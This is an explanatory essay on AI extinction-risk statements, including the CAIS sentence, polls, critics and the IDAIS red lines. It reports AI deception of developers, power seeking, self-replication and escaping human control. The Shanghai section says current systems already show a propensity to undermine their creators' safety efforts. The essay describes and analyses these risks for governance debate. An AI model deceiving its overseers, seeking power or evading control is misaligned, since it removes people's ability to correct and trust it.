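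The signatories also included people outside AI research, such as a member of the US Congress, former leaders of Estonia and Nepal, philosophers, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the musician Grimes. Many of them had no special knowledge of whether AI could kill everyone. Their signatures are evidence that the idea had become respectable, which is what CAIS wanted to show, but they add little evidence that it is true.

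LeCun signed the research-priorities letter in 2015 but had not signed this statement on the day of its release. His absence is informative because he has publicly dismissed such warnings as "AI doomism". The press release stated only that Meta's leaders had not signed, and the 2024 list does include Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI.

### The missing mechanism

Critics soon objected that the statement doesn't say how AI would cause extinction. They included Nello Cristianini, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, and Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of machine learning, who wrote a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* Ng respected some of the signatories but called for "a real conversation about the realistic risks". Even Roose, in a mostly neutral report, wrote that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen".

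The statement deliberately left out how AI might cause extinction. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories stopped at 22 words because they didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like. This strengthens the objection to the omission in one way, since outsiders may wonder whether any of the signatories really know how extinction would happen if they can't agree on it.

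People can reasonably worry about extinction from AI without settling on one scenario. Suppose there are five independent ways AI might cause extinction, each with a probability of 1%. A critic could call each one far-fetched, but the chance that at least one happens is nearly 5%. This defends the signatories' concern, though the defence would be stronger if they had listed specific scenarios.

Hendrycks listed some dangers separately, in an email that Bova quoted in Entrepreneur, which described "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI". He wrote that people could use AI to make bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, spread dangerous misinformation around the world, or come to depend on AI so heavily that shutting it down would be disruptive. Only the first is an obvious route to extinction. Misinformation doesn't kill everyone by itself, and dependence makes existing dangers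 harder to escape rather than creating new ones. Hendrycks may not have meant that each pathway could end humanity, since "societal-scale risks" is the statement's own wider category.

Krueger's mechanism, in his evidence to the Canadian committee, leads more directly to extinction:

1. Companies are trying to build systems much smarter than people in every field.
2. Developers don't know how to control such systems, so they try to give them goals that people would approve of.
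3. They can do this only approximately.
4. A superintelligent system whose goals are slightly wrong might divert the resources that people need to survive.

This is Russell's argument about a slightly wrong goal, extended to the whole population. The last step is probably the weakest, because small errors in a goal don't always lead to extreme behaviour, and Krueger said only that they "might". He also said that people don't know how to test whether a superintelligent system is safe. If that is right, nobody could rule out the last step before building such a system.

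Because the statement doesn't say how AI might cause extinction, it also gives governments no basis for choosing between policies. A government that fears AI-designed pathogens might control the sale of synthetic DNA, while one that fears a superintelligence might limit the supply of chips. Cristianini and Ng are right that the statement contains no argument for sceptics to assess and no measure that ministers could adopt. But CAIS wanted to show that many informed people were worried, and the statement could do that without an argument.

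### The companies' interests

The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) went on to ask, "Is it a marketing ploy?" Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement "might be more of the same hype". Eight years earlier, the magazine had accused other journalists of exaggerating the research-priorities letter.

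The suspicion takes two forms. One is that the warning works as an advertisement, because a product that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors like powerful products. The other is about competition. According to Roose, Altman had expressed support for a rule that makers of the largest AI models must register for a government licence. OpenAI could easily afford the lawyers and auditors this would require, while a small rival might not. Fear of extinction would help to justify the licence, and the licence would help to protect OpenAI. (Critics made a third charge, that the statement distracted from present harms, to which Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once.)

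One reply is that most of the signatories had no such company to protect. CAIS listed a university post for a little over half of the roughly 190 signatories it displayed first in 2024. But some academics also work for AI companies, which weakens the reply. Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse, for instance, are each listed with both a university and Anthropic. The reply also doesn't explain why the executives signed.

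The statement's origin is better evidence against the idea that companies invented the warning to promote themselves. Krueger, an academic, proposed it, and the text went to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, before it reached the laboratories. Krueger has since told Canadian politicians that one simple way to stop the race to superintelligence would be to "get rid of advanced AI computer chips" and the factories that make them, which no AI company would want. The companies might still have found the statement useful once they received it.

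Hendrycks's remark that some leaders had long expressed the same fears in private is also evidence against the view that the statement was marketing, since private remarks would not have served as publicity. The evidence is weaker because Hendrycks organised the statement. He later became safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, according to TIME's article *Dan Hendrycks*. The appointment shows how closely some safety campaigners and AI companies were connected, but it isn't evidence of a motive for the statement, because Musk launched xAI afterwards, in July 2023.

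The CAIS statement contains no reasoning, so its authority rests entirely on its signatories. Doubts about their motives therefore weaken that authority more than they would if readers had an argument to check, though a bad motive would not make the warning false.

### What the public thought of the sentence

Within days, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled American adults about the statement. It recruited 2,503 people through the survey website Prolific on 2 and 3 June 2023 and analysed the answers of the 2,407 who completed the poll and passed its attention checks. Because people who join such websites are not typical, it estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, politics and state, then adjusted the results to match the adult population.

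An estimated 59% of adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against. A majority of every age group was in favour, though people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree.

However, about 68% of the public worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, compared with 71% in April. Like Schneier, people could think AI belonged on a list of global problems without worrying much about it.

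Their estimates of the danger were harder to interpret. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was around 1%. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. How the question was asked probably mattered a great deal too. In April, Rethink Priorities had offered verbal options instead of percentages and estimated that 66% of adults would call extinction from AI "not at all likely". Opinion can hardly have changed that much in two months, so neither result is good evidence of what people expect.

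Only about 13% of adults put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, half the share who disagreed with the statement. Even if everyone who answered zero also disagreed, roughly half of those who disagreed thought there was some chance of extinction, so they must have objected to something else.

Rethink Priorities later asked people why they disagreed with the statement. The most common reason, according to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, was that other problems deserved priority. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, although some of them accepted that it might pose other risks. Smaller groups thought that AI would stay under human control (8.8%) or was too unsophisticated to do harm (5%). The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which had reassured Schneier, therefore seems to have reduced public support for the statement more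 than the word "extinction" did.

A second poll, from a new institute that studies public opinion on AI, used nearly the same sentence. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported that 70% of voters agreed with it. Slightly more, 76%, believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Both polls show that most Americans would accept the statement when shown it. Rethink Priorities warned that this might not translate into support for particular policies, and the sentence doesn't mention any policies that people could oppose.

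The paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that talking to the public directly about existential risk will not create the civil movement needed to demand action, despite the publicity the CAIS statement received. The low level of worry in the 2023 poll is consistent with this view.

### The argument over extinction in 2026

Krueger, who originated the statement, has since made much stronger claims. The title of his essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) repeats the opening of the 2023 sentence but replaces "a global priority" with "an overriding priority". The full title also gives his reason, that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. In an interview with Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he called human extinction "more likely than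 not" unless governments change course. With either claim in it, the statement would have attracted far fewer signatures in 2023.

Employees of AI companies have also become more willing to endorse a remedy. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

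The argument reached a much larger audience that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported more than 110 million views of his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, giving both a probability and a timeframe, which CAIS had left out. He added that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

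Numerical estimates make the claim easier to dispute, but they also bring back the confusion about terms. Axios reports that Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Lichtenberg reports the same range for an AI-driven "catastrophe", which people might survive. Axios lists both Hinton's and Hubinger's figures beside Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which needn't involve any deaths. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. That would be a loss of control and at least a catastrophe, but not extinction if some people survived. An average of these estimates would have no clear meaning because the experts were not all estimating the same outcome.

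People inside and outside the laboratories also interpret the figures differently. Axios explains that among AI researchers a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Most other people would refuse to board an aeroplane with those odds. Both reactions are reasonable. A guess made in deep uncertainty is much less reliable than a rate calculated from thousands of flights, but a passenger would not be reassured to hear that nobody could calculate the rate.

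Some observers again saw self-interest. Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's remarks as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing" by Anthropic, which was weeks from going public. Politicians reacted more strongly than they had in 2023. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was better than earlier ones. He points out that a very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and many worried about electricity prices, so they were readier to believe the worst of AI companies. On this account, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* may be half right. Warnings of extinction did eventually stir the public, but only after more tangible grievances had made people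 receptive to them.

He also describes an information cascade, in which people stop weighing their own evidence and copy those who have already taken a position. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, so 110 million views are not evidence that a belief is true or false. Similarly, the researchers and employees who signed the 2023 statement after Hinton may have known that he had signed it, and if his name persuaded them, their signatures are not independent opinions about the risk of extinction.

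## Catastrophe for all humanity in the International Dialogues statements

Five months after CAIS published its sentence about extinction, a group of Chinese and Western scientists signed a joint text on the dangers of AI that doesn't use the word "extinction". The statements the group agreed on in Beijing and Venice in 2024 don't use it either. The first text and the Beijing statement refer to "existential" risk, but the Venice statement refers only to catastrophe. Several people who agreed to these milder terms had also signed CAIS's sentence, so the wording may reflect how and why the group met more than what its members feared.

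### Who meets, and how they agree

The four convenors work on both sides of the rivalry over AI, Bengio and Russell in North America and Yao and Zhang in Beijing. After the three meetings of 2023 and 2024, the group met in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Most of the signatories at Ditchley Park were academics, but the lists on the IDAIS website show that the group then widened. The Beijing signatories included people from Chinese industry, such as Zhang Peng, head of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The newsletter AI Safety in China also listed Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, as a signatory. The Venice signatories included more people from politics and government, such as Mary Robinson, a former president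 of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui of the Singapore government's media and technology agency.

The organisers have published the timetable of the meetings but not the discussions. In Beijing, participants spent the first day on research and regulation and finished it with a statement, according to the organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). They presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day. The Venice meeting followed the same order, with policy experts and former heads of state joining after the scientists had worked on the text. On this account, the Chinese officials didn't negotiate the Beijing statement, though the participants presumably knew who would see it when they wrote it.

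FLI required 90% support for each Asilomar principle, but neither of these releases explains what counted as consensus. Participants who disliked a phrase could presumably withhold their names. In a group of about 25, one famous person's absence would be easy to notice, so each participant probably had far more influence over the wording than a typical signatory of the pause letter.

Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, quotes a version of the Venice statement in which independent funds for safety research should grow to "a third of AI research and development". In the final text, the figure is only "a significant fraction" of that spending. It was a third in both the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements, and Gardels edits the magazine of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he was probably quoting an earlier draft. The sentence about catastrophe is the same in both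 versions. If he was quoting a draft, the participants agreed on how to describe the stakes before they agreed on how much money to request.

### The wording from Ditchley Park to Venice

The Ditchley Park statement opens with "unacceptable risks to humanity". It mentions existential risk only at the end of the third paragraph, as the conclusion of a short argument. In the text printed by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the participants begin with misuse. They say people can easily get past the safety filters on current systems, which may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They then warn that future systems may escape human control altogether, and that "even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". Taking these dangers together, they believe AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

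The point about aligned systems is unusual because it concerns harm from technology that works as intended. A government could use obedient AI systems to collect its taxes, run its offices and staff its army. It would then no longer need its citizens' cooperation, so elections and strikes may lose their force. If that became permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived. Of the two words, only "existential" therefore covered the whole argument made at Ditchley Park.

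In Beijing, the participants moved the worst outcome to their first sentence, which warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Asilomar principle 21 had joined the two adjectives with only "or". The added "even" presents existential risk as more extreme and perhaps less likely. "Within our lifetimes" sounds more urgent than "in the coming decades" but is hardly more precise, since Hinton was 76 and some other signatories were decades younger.

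The Venice statement warns that losing control of AI systems, or using them maliciously, could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Its English text uses "catastrophic" six times and never uses "existential", while the Ditchley Park statement doesn't use "catastrophic". The Venice participants also thought these risks "could arrive at any time", so their statement is milder than the earlier ones about the size of the harm but more urgent about its timing.

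The phrase "for all of humanity" excludes a disaster confined to one country but includes extinction. Signatories could accept it whether they feared that AI would kill everyone or expected a worldwide collapse of banking and power supplies from which people would recover.

Reporters followed the wording more closely than they had in 2015. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) said the Beijing red lines were meant to mitigate existential risks. After the Venice dialogue, The New York Times put "Catastrophic Risks" in quotation marks in its headline, which Portside's *Sunday Science* reprinted.

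### The five red lines

An engineer can't test a system for "existential risk". The Beijing participants tried to give developers and regulators something more definite, and proposed five red lines as the start of a longer list. They are, in the text from the International Dialogues on AI Safety:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
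- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should make people substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
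- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The statement attributes the risks from AI to misuse and loss of control. The red line on weapons is mainly about misuse, while those on replication, power seeking and deception are about loss of control. If a system can copy itself to computers around the world, shutting down one data centre won't stop it. If it can also acquire money or influence, it may be able to prevent people from shutting down the other copies. If it can deceive its developers, they may not find out what it is doing in time to act.

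The participants drew the five red lines at steps that could lead to the worst outcome, while people could still intervene. None of these steps is itself a catastrophe. For example, a cyberattack that cost one bank $100 million would presumably cross a red line even if nobody was hurt. Drawing the lines there also made agreement easier, because someone who doubts that AI could end civilization may still want to ban systems that hack banks or help to design nerve agents.

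The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system is able to do, while the one on power seeking covers what it does. This difference matters for enforcement because abilities are easier to test than behaviour. A developer can test an ability before release, for example by asking a system to copy itself inside a sealed network, but a system that doesn't seek power during a test might do so later. The ban on power seeking also depends on the word "unduly". A trading program that makes a profit has increased the resources under its control, and the statement doesn't explain when that would become excessive.

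The participants seem to have known that the lines were too vague to enforce. They called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before AI systems had a meaningful chance of crossing them. They also wanted developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. Russell had been blunter at Ditchley Park, saying that developers who could not show their approach was safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

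Progress since then has made the Beijing line on cyberattacks urgent. In April 2026 the group met in London and signed a statement, printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants wrote that some AI systems could already carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They did not claim that any system had crossed the Beijing line, and they worried mostly about people using AI to attack rather than AI attacking on its own. But a system with these skills may need little more than the freedom to act alone to cross it.

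The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in 2025, names a wider range of dangers than the Beijing list, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and human rights violations. The Beijing list does not mention work or rights, on which Chinese and Western signatories might have found it harder to agree.

### The Cold War and "a global public good"

The CAIS statement cites nuclear war as a danger that deserves as much effort as AI. The Beijing statement instead draws on the nuclear age for an example of rivals working together. It says that scientists and governments coordinated "in the depths of the Cold War" and helped to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe", and it calls on humanity to coordinate again.

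The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit weapons that could have destroyed them both, even though they neither trusted each other nor stopped competing. Chinese and American officials can therefore accept this precedent without conceding that their countries should stop competing over AI. The statement also avoids assigning blame and, like the texts from Ditchley Park and Venice, names no country. The London statement was the group's first to name the United States and China, and it gives them a particular responsibility for coordination.

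Gardels took the comparison further after Venice. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto that asked scientists from East and West to meet as human beings rather than as members of nations. About thirty scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The conferences that followed won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and Gardels credits them with influencing treaties on nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence. He saw the Dialogues as a similar effort by scientists who understand a technology and fear how others will use it.

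The history is less encouraging for cooperation with China. China rejected the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested its first nuclear bomb the following year. Some nuclear weapons were also easier to verify than AI would be, because satellites can photograph missile silos, whereas a copy of an AI model fits on a few hard drives. The Venice participants proposed research on independent audits, software records and monitoring mechanisms built into AI chips, so that states could check each other's claims. They ended their statement by noting that trusted verification had made earlier agreements possible despite "broader geopolitical tensions".

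The Venice statement's other argument for cooperation is that AI safety is "a global public good". The phrase first appeared in the Ditchley Park statement and later became the title of the Venice statement. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. The eradication of smallpox is a global example, since it protects everyone, whether or not their country helped pay for it.

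AI safety fits this description fairly well. If a Chinese laboratory published a reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving their developers, American laboratories could use it too, and people in both countries would be safer. A country benefits when its rival's AI becomes safer, although it may lose when that AI becomes more powerful. But each country also has an incentive to let others pay for the research, which is the usual reason public goods are underfunded, so the statement calls for many governments and philanthropists to share the cost.

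The participants wanted states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area" separate from their competition over AI capabilities. In practice, safety and capabilities are hard to separate. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful to an army, so governments may be reluctant to share such research.

Published methods also offer no protection against a developer who ignores them. To address this, the Beijing statement proposes that countries have access to global markets only if their domestic regulations meet international standards. This would give governments a commercial reason to comply, which is stronger than an appeal to common interests, but it would also give the largest economies new leverage in trade disputes.

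### The Chinese texts

The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the Ditchley Park statement in English and Chinese without presenting either version as the original. The sentence about existential risk is stronger in Chinese. In English, AI "may pose" such a risk, while the Chinese version uses 将 (*jiāng*), which marks the future and usually means "will". The ordinary word for "may", 可能 (*kěnéng*), appears three times earlier in the same paragraph, about terrorists, loss of control and damage to institutions, but not in the sentence about existential risk.

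The difference is smaller than it looks, because both versions describe a risk and neither predicts that an existential catastrophe will happen. The English has two hedges, *may* and *risk*, and the Chinese has only the second.

The Chinese term for existential risk, 生存性风险, also has a slightly different emphasis. It combines 生存 (survival), the adjectival suffix 性, and 风险 (risk). A Chinese reader who had never heard of Bostrom would probably understand it as a threat to humanity's survival, which is closer to extinction than Bostrom's definition is. The term would less naturally describe a future in which people live comfortably under AI systems that nobody can correct. But it still isn't the same as a risk of extinction. Chinese has a separate word for extinction, 灭绝, which doesn't appear in any of the Chinese text from Ditchley Park or Venice.

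The Venice and London statements have official Chinese translations, printed with the English originals by the institute at Tsinghua that Zhang founded. The Venice text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). These translations differ from the English too:

| Statement | English | Chinese | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park | "may pose an existential risk to humanity" | 将对全人类构成生存性风险 | will pose a survival risk to all humanity |
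| Ditchley Park | "a global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | a common interest of the whole world |
| Venice | "a global public good" | 全球公共产品 | a global public good |
| Venice | "Loss of human control or malicious use" | 滥用或失控 | misuse or loss of control |
| Venice | "will arrive imminently" | 到来会更快 | will arrive sooner |
| London | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | 数千亿美元 […] 数千万条生命 | hundreds of billions of dollars […] tens of millions of lives |

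The Chinese translation of the Ditchley Park statement uses a phrase for "public good" that means only a shared interest. The Venice translation uses the economists' term, which suits an argument about who should pay. It also puts misuse before loss of control, reversing the English order, and makes the arrival of very capable AI sound less immediate. These last two changes could be read as political caution.

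The London figures suggest that mistranslation is a simpler explanation. The Chinese text gives about a tenth of the English figure for dollars at risk, but about ten times the English figure for lives. There is no obvious political reason to lower one number and raise the other, but translators can easily get large numbers wrong because Chinese and English group digits differently.

The Chinese wording from Ditchley Park also varied. In another version on the IDAIS website, the opening sentence calls the risks "unacceptable" (不可接受) to "humanity", while the Center for Human-Compatible AI printed "intolerable" (不可容忍) and "all humanity". The omission of "may" could therefore be a translator's choice that nobody debated. Even if it was deliberate, it made the warning stronger for Chinese readers, whereas softening the text for Beijing would have made it weaker.

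The website also quotes, in Chinese, the Beijing statement's lines about the Cold War. The translation keeps the hedge that catastrophe "could" arise, using 可能, but translates "coordinate" as 合作, "cooperate". The Chinese word is somewhat warmer, since rivals can coordinate just by staying out of each other's way.

Translation can also mislead in the other direction. *Existential Risk?*, a 2025 post on the blog of the SOAS China Institute in London, discusses an official Chinese policy document whose English version uses the word "existential" where the Chinese has 现实, which means only "actual" or "realistic". The document does show concern, since it includes the question of whether human civilization can survive, but searching official English translations for "existential" would be a poor way to find out what Chinese officials think about existential risk.

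### Did the participants believe less, or write for others?

The best-known Venice participants probably still believed in existential risk, even though their statement dropped the word "existential". Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Zhang and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had all signed the CAIS statement on extinction. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, between the Beijing and Venice meetings, warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that the consequences could include an enormous loss of life and the marginalization or extinction of humanity. All four convenors were among its co-authors, as were Hinton, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

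All seven signed the Venice statement four months later, so they accepted "extinction" in one text and signed another that used neither that word nor "existential". The paper also calls on developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same share as in the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements, which suggests that the texts drew on a common set of ideas. The comparison is imperfect because the paper had other authors, including Krueger, who originated the CAIS statement. One of them may have wanted the word "extinction" more than the Dialogues participants did.

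Zeng signed all three statements, including the one from Venice. Zeng, Guan and colleagues also propose red lines to prevent "AI-induced existential risks" and refer to "catastrophic threats to our existence". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged that the Chinese experts they studied seemed genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk.

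The evidence is also against a second possibility, that Chinese officials would not tolerate talk of existential risk. The organisers report that participants in Beijing discussed existential risks with senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. The organisers had an interest in reporting a warm reception, but they would have had little reason to publicise a subject that embarrassed their hosts. Xue later spoke alongside Tegmark at a Capitol Hill event called "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation", according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The US senator Bernie Sanders convened the event, so Xue may not have chosen its title, but his institute used "existential" in its headline.

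The purpose of the Venice meeting explains the change better. Participants had come to discuss how to enforce the red lines and prepare for emergencies. Tobin's New York Times report on the meeting quoted Hadfield imagining a catastrophe in six months' time, with AI models starting to improve themselves, and asking, "Who are you going to call?" Her question assumes that someone survives and can respond. Governments already have departments that respond to catastrophes, and the statement calls for similar ones for AI, with plans for severe incidents. "Existential risk" fits that request less well, because nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe.

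Zhang's remark that governments used the statements as a source for their policies supports the same conclusion. A text meant for officials who write regulations needs terms they can adopt. The wider membership probably mattered too. A former president or a serving official may be more careful about signing a claim that humanity could end than a professor who has already made it in public. The scientists worked out the text before the visiting policy experts arrived, so such caution would have affected the wording only through people who helped draft it or whose signatures the group hoped to get.

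None of these participants has explained why the word disappeared. Bengio's remarks from Beijing are consistent with either term. According to DailyAI, he told reporters that science "doesn't know how to make sure" that AGI systems are safe, and in the organisers' release he spoke of avoiding "future catastrophic outcomes of AGI". He had just signed a sentence about existential risk, and he evidently regarded "catastrophic" as an adequate word for the same fear. The change may therefore have mattered less to the people who made it than it does to readers comparing the texts.

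### Deception and loss of control in Shanghai

In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and returned to loss of control. Its earlier statements had treated deception as something future AI systems might do. The Shanghai participants wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", as quoted by IDAIS, and gave several examples.

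"Propensity" is the important addition. The Beijing red line prohibited systems that were *able* to deceive consistently, but a system might have that ability and never use it. Evidence of propensity means that some systems have tried to get around their developers' controls, at least under some conditions. It doesn't show that any of them crossed the Beijing line, which requires the deception to be consistent and to concern the other prohibited behaviours.

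The stakes were as high as in the Venice statement. Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, reported for the Chinese news site Huanqiu that the participants took evidence that today's systems deceive their developers as a sign that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control or fall into criminal hands, with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). The statement's full Chinese title gives its aim as protecting human wellbeing (人类福祉), which is gentler than any of the three earlier descriptions of the stakes.

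The evidence supports only part of this argument. A system that misleads its developers shows that training does not always produce honesty and that developers can't rely on what a system reports about itself. Whether a much more capable system would escape control depends on how much safety methods improve by then and on the system's goals. Deception also has little to do with criminal use of AI, since an honest system could help criminals too. But the argument is better supported than the one at Ditchley Park, where participants warned of a loss of control without citing any behaviour that suggested it.

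Gu compares the Beijing red lines to the golden headband in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, which tightens around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. This kind of control depends on others seeing the misbehaviour, which a deceptive AI system might hide. At the later Shanghai meeting, participants therefore asked for red lines that states can verify, monitoring before and after release, and research on systems that are safe by design instead of made safe afterwards.

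Tegmark and Hendrycks both signed the Shanghai statement, which reportedly warned of catastrophe, although neither had signed in Beijing or Venice. Tegmark's institute had organised the pause letter, and Hendrycks's centre had organised the extinction statement. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a speech from a year after the Shanghai statement in which the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for measures "to forestall loss of control" of AI. The memo collects statements favourable to cooperation, so it isn't a balanced survey of Chinese policy, and it doesn't establish that Xi took the phrase from the Dialogues.

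## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The red lines that the Dialogues proposed in Beijing don't mention jobs, discrimination or the pay of people who label data for AI systems. Some critics of the open letters think that this kind of omission does real damage, because talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Their argument has four steps:

1. The public, journalists and politicians have limited attention.
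2. Warnings of a future catastrophe take a large share of it.
3. Much of that share would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms therefore get less attention than they would have had, and less regulation.

Critics rarely state the third step, that attention to extinction comes at the expense of attention to present harms, but the argument fails without it. If stories about extinction replace stories about new phones, the victims of a biased algorithm lose no coverage. The argument also depends on what would have happened without the warnings, so a rise or fall in attention to present harms after 2023 isn't enough to refute or confirm it.

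### The charge in its makers' words

The worry that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms predates the pause letter. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one scholar said that Tegmark and Bostrom tell wonderful stories about AGI, which makes it easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean AGI is the greatest risk.

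The best-known version came from four researchers whose work the pause letter cites in its first footnote. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models. They answered the letter on 31 March 2023 in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They thought three harms were really at stake:

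- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few firms.
- Synthetic media are spreading rapidly, which reproduces oppression and endangers the supply of reliable information.
- Power is concentrating in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

The four researchers claimed that the letter addressed none of these harms. That is too strong, because it includes a question about whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and the researchers agreed with its call for watermarks on synthetic media and its line about unelected tech leaders. But the letter does not mention exploited workers or stolen data. It also treats the technology as something society must adapt to, whereas the researchers wanted regulation to shape what companies build.

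They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a central moral concern. They called it "a dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms, and associated FLI with a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonize space. This is a claim about why people issue such warnings, which is a separate question from whether the warnings distract anyone from present harms.

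They also argued that phrases like "digital minds" make people credit software with agency, when accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". A reader who pictures an AI system escaping may forget to ask who built it and who profits. This could happen even if newspapers gave present harms plenty of space, so counting articles can't refute this objection.

Margaret Mitchell put the charge more personally to Reuters: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

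After the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* joined the critics, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a passage quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* later made a scholarly version of the argument that focuses on inequality between countries, and mainly on whose fears set the agenda. It quotes an earlier argument by one of its authors that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and mentions the misinformation wars that Kenya went through before large language models existed. But its authors don't want existential risks "downplayed entirely", and they think the usual focus on immediate harms also serves the global South poorly.

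### "Yes/and" instead of "either/or"

The Future of Life Institute replied to the four researchers' statement the same day. It called present harms "deeply concerning" and said that present and future risks "are not mutually exclusive challenges". As evidence, it listed measures it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act, action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons. It has continued this kind of work, and in March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

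Hendrycks similarly said of the extinction statement that the choice was "yes/and", not "either/or". In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he asked governments to confront the risk to human existence "as we grapple with immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment".

Both replies show that a person can consistently care about both kinds of harm, which few critics would deny. Critics are worried about limited resources. For example, a legislature may have time to pass only one of two compatible bills.

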